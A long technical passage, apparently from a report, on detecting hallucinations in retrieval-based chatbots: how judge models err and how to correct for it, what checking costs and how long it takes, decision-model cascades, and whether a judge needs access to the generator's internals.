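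Tests of repeated runs suggest that many judge errors repeat from run to run. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. Between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which MagicSchool uses for most of its checks, was at the upper end. MagicSchool runs its judges at the default temperature, which should produce more variation, but perhaps only on some items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges at temperature 1 changed about 14% of their verdicts on average. Verdicts on many questions never changed, while those on a few were nearly evenly split.

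A judge that gives the same verdict on repeated runs can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that two judges with self-agreement above 0.95 still strongly favored answers in a particular position.

MagicSchool's own results also suggest that many flags can be false alarms. When the team ran three of its judges three times instead of once, with the same rubrics, flags fell by about 40% on average. Each of these judges had flagged fewer than 2% of the cases on a single run, so almost every flag would have disappeared if the runs had been independent.

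*Rating Roulette* tested repeated runs on a task closer to checking groundedness, deciding whether a summary is consistent with its source article. It used a majority vote of three runs instead of requiring all three to agree. The vote raised the balanced accuracy of the best judge, Qwen 3, from 79.4% to 80.6%. If the runs' errors had been independent, its accuracy would have reached about 89%. The other two judges gained 2.3 and 2.5 points.

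A second model can remove some verifier errors that persist across repeated runs. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 rechecked every flag using the same passages. It rejected only 3.7% of a sample of claims that the first verifier had accepted, but it repeated 46% of the first verifier's false alarms, so the two models' errors were strongly correlated. Requiring both models to flag a claim would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 18% of the real errors that the first verifier had caught.

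Adding still more models helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one text entails or contradicts another. The study estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth from the average correlation between its members' errors, φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of 0.391, the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test included many items on which people also disagree, so agreement may be more reliable on easier claims. High confidence doesn't rule out shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), another judging model made 84 errors with high confidence, and a panel of three language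 models gave the same wrong answer on 73 of them.

Rechecking a claim with different evidence may filter out false alarms better than asking the same question again. Masimov and colleagues ran the same verifier with four ways of retrieving guideline passages. Of the claims flagged under all four, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. But requiring all four flags would have caught only 31 of the 59 known hallucinations.

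### Estimating the true rate from a faulty judge

The correction given earlier for pass rates can also be written in terms of flags. The share of claims that a judge flags, q, is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

q = br + (1 − b)f

Solving for the base rate gives:

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models. To use it, a team draws a random sample of claims from its logs and has people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team then measures r on the claims people marked as hallucinated and f on the rest.

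Suppose the Leiden verifier flags 30% of a month's claims. The estimated hallucination rate is (0.300 − 0.271) / (0.858 − 0.271), or 4.9%, about a sixth of the share it flagged.

This estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false alarm rate, f, because f is so close to the flagged share. If the team measured f on 500 good claims, the true value could easily be four percentage points higher or lower. If f were 23%, the estimated hallucination rate would be about 11%. If f were 31%, the estimate would be negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) rightly calls meaningless. The data would therefore be compatible with almost no hallucinations or with a rate of 11%. An error in recall, r, matters less here. If r were really 0.70, the estimate would rise only from 4.9% to 6.8%.

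When hallucinations are rare, most of the labeling effort should go into measuring false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labeled examples of each kind, then using the judge's errors on them to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within five percentage points. That margin would let someone tell a bad chatbot from a good one, but not a hallucination rate of 1% from one of 4%.

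The correction also becomes unstable when r and f are close, since it divides by their difference. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested Mistral Large as a judge of two models' answers to biology questions. The difference was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. Because r and f can differ between generators, a team should measure them again when it changes its generator. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing one model's error rates for another made the more accurate model look worse.

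Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ works better with weak judges. It starts from the error rate in the hand-labeled sample and uses the judge only to adjust that rate, giving the judge less weight if its verdicts are not very informative. However, it needs labeled answers from each generator.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report the uncorrected rate while false alarms are negligible and correct it once the false-alarm rate f reaches about a tenth of the flagged share. If the measured rate suddenly jumps, they rerun the labeling model on the same items and have experts check the ones that contributed most to the jump before accepting it as real.

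No correction can help if a check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The judge's notes had often described such problems, but the company had never connected the judge's scores to the gate. With q at zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less whatever the true rate is, so the company could learn about these defects only by having people read conversations that had passed.

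## What the checks cost and how long they take

Repeated runs, extra judges and wider searches can all reduce errors, but each adds model calls or searches to every answer. Checking costs little at a few hundred answers a day, but at a million it can cost from a few hundred dollars a day to a few hundred thousand, depending on the method.

### The cost of checking one answer

The cost depends on how many claims the answer contains, how many searches and model calls each claim needs, and how much text each call reads and writes:

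cost per answer = n × (s × p_search + m × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out))

Here n is the number of claims, s the searches per claim and m the model calls per claim. Each call reads t_in tokens and writes t_out tokens, and the p terms are the prices of one search, one token read and one token written. For a judge that reads the whole answer once, n = 1, m = 1 and s = 0. Running it three times makes m = 3 and triples the cost.

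Suppose a RAG system gives its generator 3,000 tokens of source text and the answers average 300 tokens and 8.7 claims, roughly as in the Leiden experiment. A judge that checks the whole answer at once reads 3,300 tokens. A judge that checks each claim separately reads 26,400 tokens, because it rereads the full source with each of the 8.7 claims, which average about 34 tokens.

### A budget for a million answers a day

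The table shows the cost of the reading for a million such answers a day. OpenAI's price list in late November 2026, *Flagship models*, gives a price for GPT-6.2 Sol of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. For the small model, GPT-6 Luna, it gives only a discounted rate of $0.05 per million tokens read. The table uses Luna's full rate of $0.10, from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), and doubles the discounted caching rates to match.

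| Check | Tokens read per day | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per answer | 3.3 billion | $330 | $6,600 |
| One call per claim | 26.4 billion | $2,640 | $52,800 |
| One call per claim, source cached | 26.4 billion | $640 | $10,400 |
| One search and one call per claim | 69.9 billion | $94,000 | $227,000 |

Writing the answers with GPT-6.2 Sol as well would cost about $9,000 a day. One judge call per answer would add almost three quarters to that cost, and checking each claim without caching would cost nearly six times as much as writing the answers. OpenAI's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs four times as much as Sol.

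Caching lets a provider reuse its processing of text that several calls share. With GPT-6.2 Sol, storing the source for 30 minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens instead of $2, but each later reading costs $0.10. This cuts the bill for checking separate claims by 80%. The source has to come before the claim in the prompt, because providers reuse only text at the start. The first call has to store the source before the others can use it, so the calls can't all start at once. A company could instead check every claim in a single call, which reads the source once, but a mistake about one claim might then affect the verdicts on others.

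Caching saves little when a judge makes only one call per answer, unless many answers use the same passages in the same order. That might happen with a store's returns page, but probably not with a large collection of legal documents.

The table leaves out the cost of what the judge writes. A yes or no costs almost nothing, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer would add $10,000 a day with GPT-6.2 Sol, more than the $6,600 for reading. Splitting answers into claims also adds about $3,600 a day with Sol, because the model has to write out most of the answer again.

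For the search-based version, OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and bills the text they return at the model's usual rate. The table assumes 8,000 tokens per search, the fixed amount that OpenAI bills for two older models. With the small model, search fees make up $87,000 of the $94,000, so making fewer searches would save far more than using a cheaper model. At 3 searches per answer, as in EAVer, the fees would be $30,000 a day. SAFE made 107 searches per answer on a benchmark of long answers, and at that rate the fees would be about $1.07 million a day.

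### Calls in sequence and in parallel

Two checks that cost the same can have very different delays. A check that makes its calls one after another takes the sum of their times, while one that makes them all at once takes only as long as the slowest call. Suppose the four claims in the headphone reply take 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5 seconds to judge. Checking them in sequence takes 3 seconds, and checking them in parallel takes 1.5.

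The more calls a check runs in parallel, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow, so the average time per call is a poor guide to the longest waits. If one call in 50 takes longer than 3 seconds, independently of the others, a check with nine parallel calls will keep about 17% of users waiting more than 3 seconds.

Parallel calls can also slow each other down. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, ran two detectors at the same time in a shared machine, each on its own Nvidia A100 data center chip. Running both took 1.33 times as long as the slower one should have taken alone.

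Some steps have to wait for others. A check can't judge claims before extracting them, and a model that bases its second search query on the first results can't run both searches at once. SAFE can make up to 13 calls for one fact. If all 13 ran in sequence and took a second each, the check would take 13 seconds even if it handled every fact in parallel.

The Datadog judge described earlier also has two steps. According to Biswas and Vernier, one model first writes its reasoning and fills in the list of disagreements with no restrictions on format. A second, smaller model then converts the result to a fixed format. Using a smaller model saves money, but the extra call still adds delay. The delay matters less for Datadog's product, which monitors answers in production, than it would for an inline check.

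### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Most chat products show text as the generator writes it, a practice called streaming. A generator that writes 50 tokens per second takes 6 seconds to finish a 300-token answer, but with streaming the user can start reading almost immediately. If an inline check needs the complete answer and takes 0.3 seconds, the user sees nothing for 6.3 seconds. Almost all of that wait comes from giving up streaming, so a faster check would barely shorten it.

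As a compromise, a system can hold back and check one sentence at a time. A 25-token sentence takes half a second to write, so with the same 0.3-second check the user would see the first one after about 0.8 seconds. But a sentence can be misleading just because the rest of the answer omits something. "You can return the headphones within 30 days" is fine if the next sentence adds that the box must be unopened, but the check runs before that next sentence is finished. Each sentence also needs its own call, which has to process the source again.

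The rule for combining verdicts determines how early a streaming check can act. If one failed claim is enough to fail the answer, the check can stop the text at the first failure, although the user has already read everything before it. The check can't reject an answer until it is complete if the rule passes any answer with one good part.

Amazon's relevance check uses the second rule. It divides a response into chunks and treats the whole response as relevant if any chunk is. AWS therefore warns that, with streaming, a user may receive an entire response before the service marks it as irrelevant. The warning concerns relevance, not grounding, but any check that waits for the full text of a streamed answer can also flag it too late, after the customer has acted on it.

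### Measured delays

The next table compares published figures for delay. Liu et al. and Rathmayr et al. both used the RAGTruth test set, and Liu et al. left out only 25 answers, so their figures cover almost the same texts. The table also includes HaluGate, a detector announced in December 2025 by vLLM, an open-source project for running language models.

| Check | Delay | Where it ran | Source of the figure |
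|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, smaller and larger versions | 53 and 81 ms | A100 | Rathmayr and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Probe on the hidden states of a separate model | 60–198 ms | A100 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Small prompted judge (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 41 ms | A different A100 | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| MiniCheck | 131 ms | GTX 1080, an old gaming card | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| HaluGate | 76–162 ms | Ordinary processor (CPU) | Its developers, December 2025 |
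| Google's grounding check | Under 500 ms | Google's servers | Google, the seller |
| Five decision models | 0.26–0.62 s | Providers' servers | Liu and colleagues, October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol as a judge | 2.0 s | OpenAI's servers | Liu and colleagues |

Kovács and Recski, who built LettuceDetect, also helped measure it. Google Cloud's figure is a design target, not a published measurement, and the documentation doesn't give the length of text it applies to. The times for hosted models include sending the text over the internet. The A100 times cover only the computation, so a company that runs LettuceDetect on a remote server would have to add some network delay.

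Even so, the small detectors are clearly faster than a large judge that writes its verdict, but speed alone is a poor reason to choose one. The judge that took 41 milliseconds had an AUROC of only 0.661 and almost never output "yes" when asked whether an answer contained unsupported text.

Delay also depends on the length of the text, and the effect differs between checks. On a pool of mostly shorter texts, the larger LettuceDetect took 37 milliseconds and the probe on the smallest model took 49. On RAGTruth, the probe was faster, taking 60 milliseconds while LettuceDetect took 81. A company should therefore time checks on its own documents.

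Methods that sample the generator repeatedly take much longer. Rathmayr and colleagues say that semantic entropy costs five to ten times as much as generating one answer and adds seconds of delay per question. Biswas and Vernier, whose employer sells a competing kind of check, also say that regenerating answers often raises costs five to ten times. At that rate, answers that cost $9,000 a day to write would cost $45,000 to $90,000 a day to check. The samples can run in parallel with the original answer, so the delay may increase much less than the cost.

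Small detectors can also be cheap to run. The larger LettuceDetect would take 22.5 hours to check a million answers at 81 milliseconds each, so one A100 could just keep up with a million answers a day if they arrived at an even rate. A company would probably need several chips, because traffic has peaks and every RAGTruth example is shorter than the 3,300 tokens in the budget.

### Skipping answers that need no check

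To save time, HaluGate first uses a small classifier to determine from the user's request whether the answer needs checking. The classifier takes about 12 milliseconds to separate factual questions, such as "When was Einstein born?", from requests for poems, opinions or help with code. If the question is factual and the generator has used a tool, such as a database, a word-level detector compares the answer with the tool's output. An entailment model then checks each passage the detector flagged, removes the flag if the tool's output supports the passage, and otherwise labels the passage contradicted or unsupported.

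The range of 76 to 162 milliseconds covers all these stages. The lower figure is the sum of their median times, and the higher is the sum of their 99th-percentile times. The stages are rarely all slow at once, so the higher figure may be too high for short texts. It is too low for longer ones, because the detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds with a 4,000-token source and 365 with a 16,000-token one. The entailment model also runs separately on each marked passage, so answers with more errors should take longer.

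vLLM calls this delay negligible compared with the 5 to 30 seconds that a generator typically needs to write an answer. That is reasonable for a product that already waits for the complete answer. For one that streams, the check adds the writing time as well. HaluGate's option of attaching a warning as a web header has the same problem, because a server normally sends the headers before the text.

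The developers also claim that screening makes the system 72.2% more efficient when about 35% of requests are not factual. But if the skipped answers are of average length, skipping them can save at most about 35% of the detector's work. The larger figure must depend on something else, which the developers do not explain in the announcement.

Screening misses any hallucination in the answers it skips. The classifier was right about 96.4% of requests in the developers' own test, but some requests don't fit either category. "Write a cheerful product description for these headphones" is creative writing, but the description may contain a false promise about returns. Answers to coding requests can include functions that don't exist. If the generator answers a factual question without consulting a tool, HaluGate has nothing to compare the answer with, so it only marks the answer as unverified.

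On its own, the detector has an F1 of 59%. Its developers say that it misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model checks only what the detector flags, so it can remove some of the wrong flags but can't catch the hallucinations that the detector missed.

### Decision models

A decision model is a judge that chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing an explanation. It produces only one token, so it is fast and its output costs almost nothing. Liu and colleagues tested five decision models against GPT-6 Sol, which wrote out a verdict and its own estimate of the probability. The results for RAGTruth are below.

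| Judge | Hallucinated answers missed | Good answers flagged | Cost per million answers | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's pplx-decider | 31% | 3% | $34 | 0.34 s |
| TypeSafe AI's jev | 21% | 14% | $83 | 0.28 s |
| Liquid AI's d1 | 41% | 7% | $67 | 0.32 s |
| Cloudflare's clef | 60% | 3% | $408 | 0.62 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 70% | $164 | 0.26 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6% | 29% | $4,100 | 2.0 s |

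Perplexity's model and GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, although Perplexity's cost less than a hundredth as much. But they made opposite errors. Suppose that 2% of a million answers a day were hallucinated and these error rates still applied:

- Perplexity's model would catch about 13,700 of the 20,000 hallucinated answers and raise 31,000 false alarms.
- GPT-6 Sol would catch about 18,800 and raise 282,000.

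If employees spent one minute on each of Sol's false alarms, the work would take 4,700 hours a day, and the wages would be far higher than the bill for the judge. Some of those false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators overlooked, but even if half of them were, reviewers would still waste more than 2,000 hours a day. A company that only logs the verdicts would avoid this cost.

The cheaper judge, Perplexity's model, is weakest on answers with a single error. It caught 96% of the answers in which annotators had marked three or more passages, but only 57% of those with one marked passage. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the latter. If a generator rarely makes mistakes, most of its bad answers will probably contain only one, so the cheaper judge could miss more than the 31% in the table.

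GPT-6 Luna was the cheap option in the budget, but it flagged 70% of good answers on this task. Liu and colleagues used it as a decision model with a single prompt. It might do better with another prompt or if it could write out its reasoning first, though writing out its reasoning would make it slower and more expensive.

Without a source text, the judges had to rely on what they had learned in training. GPT-6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 81.6% at spotting statements that contradict known facts, compared with 78.9% for the best decision model. On invented facts and overclaims, GPT-6 Luna was slightly better than Sol (82.7% to 82.1%). The decision models were further behind at finding contradictions within a text and violations of instructions.

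The probabilities are useful but too unreliable to take at face value. Four of the decision models were mildly overconfident, with average confidence 4 to 12 percentage points above their accuracy. The gap was 18 points for GPT-6 Luna and 16 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the correct one had the higher confidence 67% to 73% of the time, depending on the decision model.

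### Sending uncertain cases to another judge

Even moderately informative confidence can save money. In a cascade, one judge examines every answer and passes only those it is unsure about to another. The average cost is:

cost = c₁ + d × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two judges and d is the share of answers passed on. If Perplexity's model sent a quarter of the RAGTruth answers to GPT-6 Sol, a million answers would cost about $1,060 instead of $4,100. The average delay would be 0.84 seconds, but a quarter of users would wait about 2.3 seconds, longer than if Sol had checked everything.

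Liu and colleagues tested cascades made only of decision models, starting with the most accurate one for each type of error. On RAGTruth, the best cascade reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, 1.9 points higher than GPT-6 Sol. It also beat Sol by 2.6 points on invented facts and by 0.6 points on contradicted facts, though the 0.6-point lead could be due to chance. These cascades cost 1.2% to 3.3% as much as Sol and took about a fifth of the time.

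The team chose how many answers to pass on using the same data it used to report the results, so the results are slightly optimistic. When it chose the shares on part of the data and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points, though it still chose the models and their order using all the data. A bigger limitation is that a cascade can't correct a confident error by its first judge, because that answer never reaches another judge. Passing on more answers also doesn't always help. Accuracy peaked when the strongest model passed on 20% to 30% of answers, then fell as weaker models decided more cases.

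Rathmayr and colleagues tried a similar idea with worse results. They scored every answer with LettuceDetect but used a probe's score instead when LettuceDetect was uncertain. This ranked answers better, raising AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029, but lowered F1 by 0.026 to 0.042 even at the best threshold. The two detectors distribute their scores differently, so a threshold that suits one is wrong for the other. Liu and colleagues' cascade did not have this problem, probably because each judge applies its own threshold before giving a verdict.

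Averaging the two scores for every answer worked better than replacing some of the scores, and raised F1 from 0.792 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.820. But the company then has to run both detectors on every answer, which eliminates the saving.

### Checking a sample of the logs

A company that only needs to know how often its chatbot is wrong can check a random sample. At the budget's prices, running GPT-6.2 Sol once on each answer in a 1% sample of a million daily answers costs $66 a day. If the judge flags 2% of those 10,000 answers, it would probably flag between about 1.7% and 2.3% of the full million. The judge's errors are likely to matter more than this sampling error, and a larger sample doesn't remove them.

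Sampling also finds rare problems slowly. If a bug affects 10 answers a day, a 1% sample will include one of them about every ten days. The company might find it sooner by sampling more heavily from new features or from questions about recently changed documents, but it would need to analyze those samples separately from the random one.

Checks also cost less per token when nobody is waiting for the result. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for large batches. For some models, it offers 30% off background requests with a two-hour limit and 40% off those with an eight-hour limit. At the batch rate, GPT-6.2 Sol could check every answer in the budget for $3,300 a day, but customers would read the answers before they were checked.

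### Falling prices

Some of these savings may be temporary, because prices have been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of judging fell at the same rate, the $52,800 daily bill for checking every claim with a model like GPT-6.2 Sol would drop to about $4,100 after one year and $310 after two.

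The actual cost could fall more slowly. The estimate in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) is based on five benchmarks that cover math, science and games of skill, not the checking of answers against documents. The cost also falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year, which would leave the bill at about $11,000 after a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

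Companies also save money only if they keep the same standard and switch to cheaper models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens read. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10. But GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol all cost $2, so a company that always used the newest Sol got a better judge but paid the same price per token.

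Some costs don't depend on the price of tokens. If tokens became 13 times cheaper but search fees stayed the same, the small-model version of the search-based check would cost about $87,500 a day, only 7% less than now. Employees would also spend as much time on false alarms as they do now, unless the judges became more accurate.

Changing to a smaller model or a decision model can reduce both price and delay, but cutting a model's price does not make it faster. OpenAI's faster service, Ultrafast, costs three times the standard rate for GPT-6.2 Sol, and will cost six times the standard rate from March 2027. One judge call per answer would then cost $39,600 a day instead of $6,600. Even with Ultrafast, a check that needs the complete answer would have to wait for the generator to finish writing it.

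## Whether a judge needs the generator's internals when the source is supplied

In this section, a hallucination is a statement that the supplied source does not support, so the judge has both the source and the answer. A common objection to judge models is that they cannot see the computation inside the generator. If that limits their accuracy, paying for a better judge would help only up to a point.

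### The argument in premises

In full, the objection goes like this:

1. Whether an answer is hallucinated depends on how the generator produced it.
2. The text does not show everything about how the generator produced it.
3. A judge sees only the text.
4. Therefore there is a level of accuracy that no judge can pass, however capable it is.

An answer's text leaves out much of how the generator produced it, since many different computations can end in the same sentence. Belikova and Rykov note that signals from inside a generator may reveal failures that are not evident from its output. However, it is doubtful that a hallucination depends on how the generator produced the answer. The judge here also has the source, not just the answer's text.

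### The data-processing principle

The conclusion relies on a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be some fact about how the generator produced its answer, H its hidden states, T the text and V the judge's verdict. If the text depends on X only through the hidden states, and the verdict depends on X only through the text, then:

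I(X; V) ≤ I(X; T) ≤ I(X; H)

Each step can only preserve or lose information about X. Suppose X is whether a generator guessed its answer or looked it up. If it does each half the time and writes the same sentence either way, the sentence contains no information about X. Any judge that reads only the sentence will be right about X half the time on average, while someone who can read the hidden states might do better.

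The inequality does not determine how much information each step loses. The text may keep everything that matters for a particular question, in which case the upper limit on the judge's accuracy is 100%.

It also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Mathematically, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code can't use it until the messages are decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The hidden states of any model that reads the text, even one that did not write it, can therefore be useful even if they contain nothing that isn't already in the text.

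Finally, the inequality limits what a judge can learn about things that reach it only through the answer. The source reaches the judge directly.

### Two generators that write the same sentence

Suppose two generators receive the returns page that allows 30 days, and both write, "You can return the headphones within 30 days." One took the number from the page, while the other ignored the page and guessed 30 because many stores have that policy.

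The page supports the sentence in both cases, so both answers are grounded. Someone who could see inside the generators would learn which one had guessed, but would have no reason to change either label. Groundedness is a relation between two texts, and the judge has both of them. In the notation above, if G is the groundedness label and S is the source:

I(G; H | S, T) = 0

Once the source and the answer are known, the generator's hidden states add no information about the label. This holds even if the labelers made mistakes, as long as they saw only the source and the answer. A judge can still be wrong because it misreads a passage or because people disagree about whether an inference is fair, but access to the generator would not, in principle, solve either problem.

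If lucky guesses counted as hallucinations, the objection would hold, because the two sentences are identical and that would limit accuracy. But the check would then have to flag a correct statement that the returns page supports, which wouldn't help a customer who wants to know the return window.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for citations. If a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, the citation is correct. It is faithful only if the document also influenced the answer. A model that already knew the answer and then looked for a document to match it would produce the same output.

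The team tested this behavior, which it calls post-rationalization, on Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents without any factual context, and asked the questions again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, and 57% of the time if the model had rated it relevant but not cited it before. In the paper's summary, the team reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure comes from documents altered to induce such citations and probably overstates the rate for ordinary ones. A groundedness check could also catch many of these citations without information about how the model produced them, because a document that merely contains the words "Emperor penguin" does not support a claim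 about the largest penguin.

### Whether the process predicts later answers

The best reply to the thought experiment is that the two generators will not keep giving the same answer. Suppose the store changes its policy to 14 days:

| | Page says 30 days | Page says 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Generator that reads the page | "30 days", grounded | "14 days", grounded |
| Generator that guesses | "30 days", grounded | "30 days", contradicted |

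A company would want to know that the generator is guessing before the policy changes, but a groundedness check can only catch the bad answer once it appears. Several methods are meant to measure how much a generator relies on its source.

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) computes two kinds of score from the generator's internals. The external context score uses attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier text. For each head, the method takes the 10% of source tokens that get the most attention and measures how similar their hidden states are to the latest token's. The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. These layers are thought to store much of what a model learned in training. An answer looks suspicious if its external scores are low and its parametric scores are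 high.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average external scores on good answers than on hallucinated ones. Disturbing the heads and feed-forward layers most closely linked to hallucination affected the model's predictions of good answers much more than disturbing other parts did, which suggests that the link is causal. The token-by-token version of the method had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, depending on the generator.

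*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces the retrieved documents with random ones and measures how much the predicted tokens change. In the headphone example, the probability of "30" should fall sharply for the generator that uses the page and barely change for the one that answers without it. A second score measures how late in the model's layers the prediction settles on the final token, since a late change suggests that the model is adding knowledge from training. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth and 0.92 to 0.99 on another dataset, HalluRAG.

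These results show that reliance on the source is related to hallucination. They are weaker evidence for the reply, because both studies compare the scores with labels on the same answers. A company can't use either result to tell how often a generator with a low reliance score will fail after a document changes.

A simpler way to find out is to change the returns page to say 14 days and ask the question again. Wallat and colleagues propose a similar condition for faithful citations, under which the model should either change its statement or get the information from somewhere else if the relevant information in the cited document changes. The test requires rerunning the generator but doesn't require access to its internals, so it also works with a commercial model.

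The reliance scores do not seem to need the generator's own internals either. Yeh and colleagues had other models compute the scores for each generator's answers. Llama 2 7B did as well as or better than Llama 3 8B at detecting hallucinations in Llama 3 8B's own answers. In *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025), classifiers trained on similar scores from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, also worked on answers by GPT-4.1-mini.

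A score from a stand-in model can't measure whether the original generator used the page. The stand-in would give the two headphone answers the same score, because the source and the sentence are the same in both cases. If such scores still detect hallucinations, they must be measuring something about how well the answer fits the source.

### Reading the hidden states of a separate model

Rathmayr and colleagues tested this idea directly with Grounding Probes. An observer model, which had no part in writing the answer, reads the source, the question and the finished answer once and generates no text. The method averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens, at one layer near the middle of the model, and compresses the result to 512 numbers. A linear classifier then turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer contains something unsupported.

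The team trained one probe for each of four observers on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth and tested the probes on another 2,700. The probes had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. When the team instead asked the same four models whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, the AUROCs were 0.418 to 0.728. Every model's probe beat its direct answers by at least 0.166. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than guessing when asked, but its probe scored 0.888.

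Averaging hidden states over the answer gave an AUROC at least 0.10 higher than reading a single token's hidden state. Using a middle layer instead of the last one raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.08.

The comparison with prompted judges is not entirely fair, because the probes learned from 15,090 labeled answers while the judges had no examples and a single untuned prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore treat the judges' results as a lower bound. LettuceDetect offers a fairer comparison because it also learned from RAGTruth's labels. Its larger version had an AUROC of 0.864 on the same answers, 0.030 below the best probe. Much of the gap between the probes and the prompted judges may therefore come from training on this kind of data.

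### Tests on six generators

RAGTruth contains answers from six generators, so the team could test whether one probe works for all of them. The figures below are for the largest observer, Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Generator | Answers with a hallucination | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
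| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |

The average of the six is 0.857, below the 0.894 for all the answers pooled. Pooling makes the task easier because many pairs then contain a bad answer from an unreliable generator and a good one from GPT-4. A probe can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the weaker generator's style.

All six generators also appear in the training data. To test whether the probe's performance depends on this, the team retrained it with one generator left out at a time. In RAGTruth, all six generators receive every source text, so in one version the team also removed the test's source texts from the training data. The AUROC fell by 0.003 on average. The results varied by generator, and the team concludes that leaving one out lowers the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

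Training the same kind of probe on a generator's own hidden states would test the objection directly. Rathmayr and colleagues did not do this, but results for Llama 2 13B's answers on RAGTruth allow a rough comparison. SAPLMA, the first method in the table, is an older probe trained on the generator's hidden states. Its result comes from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
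| SAPLMA | The generator's hidden states | 0.803 |
| ReDeEP, best version | The generator's attention heads and feed-forward layers | 0.824 |
| LUMINA | The generator's predictions and layers | 0.857 |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | The source and answer | 0.885 |
| Grounding Probe | A separate model's hidden states | 0.916 |

Rathmayr and colleagues describe LUMINA's 0.857 as a result for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so they don't claim to improve on it. But Yeh and colleagues report it for Llama 2 13B in their main results.

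The two methods without access to the generator did best in the table, which suggests that judges can work well without the generator's internals. This does not prove that the internals are less useful, because the observer was a newer model than the generator, LUMINA does not train on labels, and SAPLMA reads only the last token.

### Limits of the Grounding Probes results

All six generators date from 2023, and newer models may make subtler errors. Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, RAGTruth, so a probe could partly be learning its annotators' habits. When tested on another dataset, HaluEval, probes trained on RAGTruth reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.

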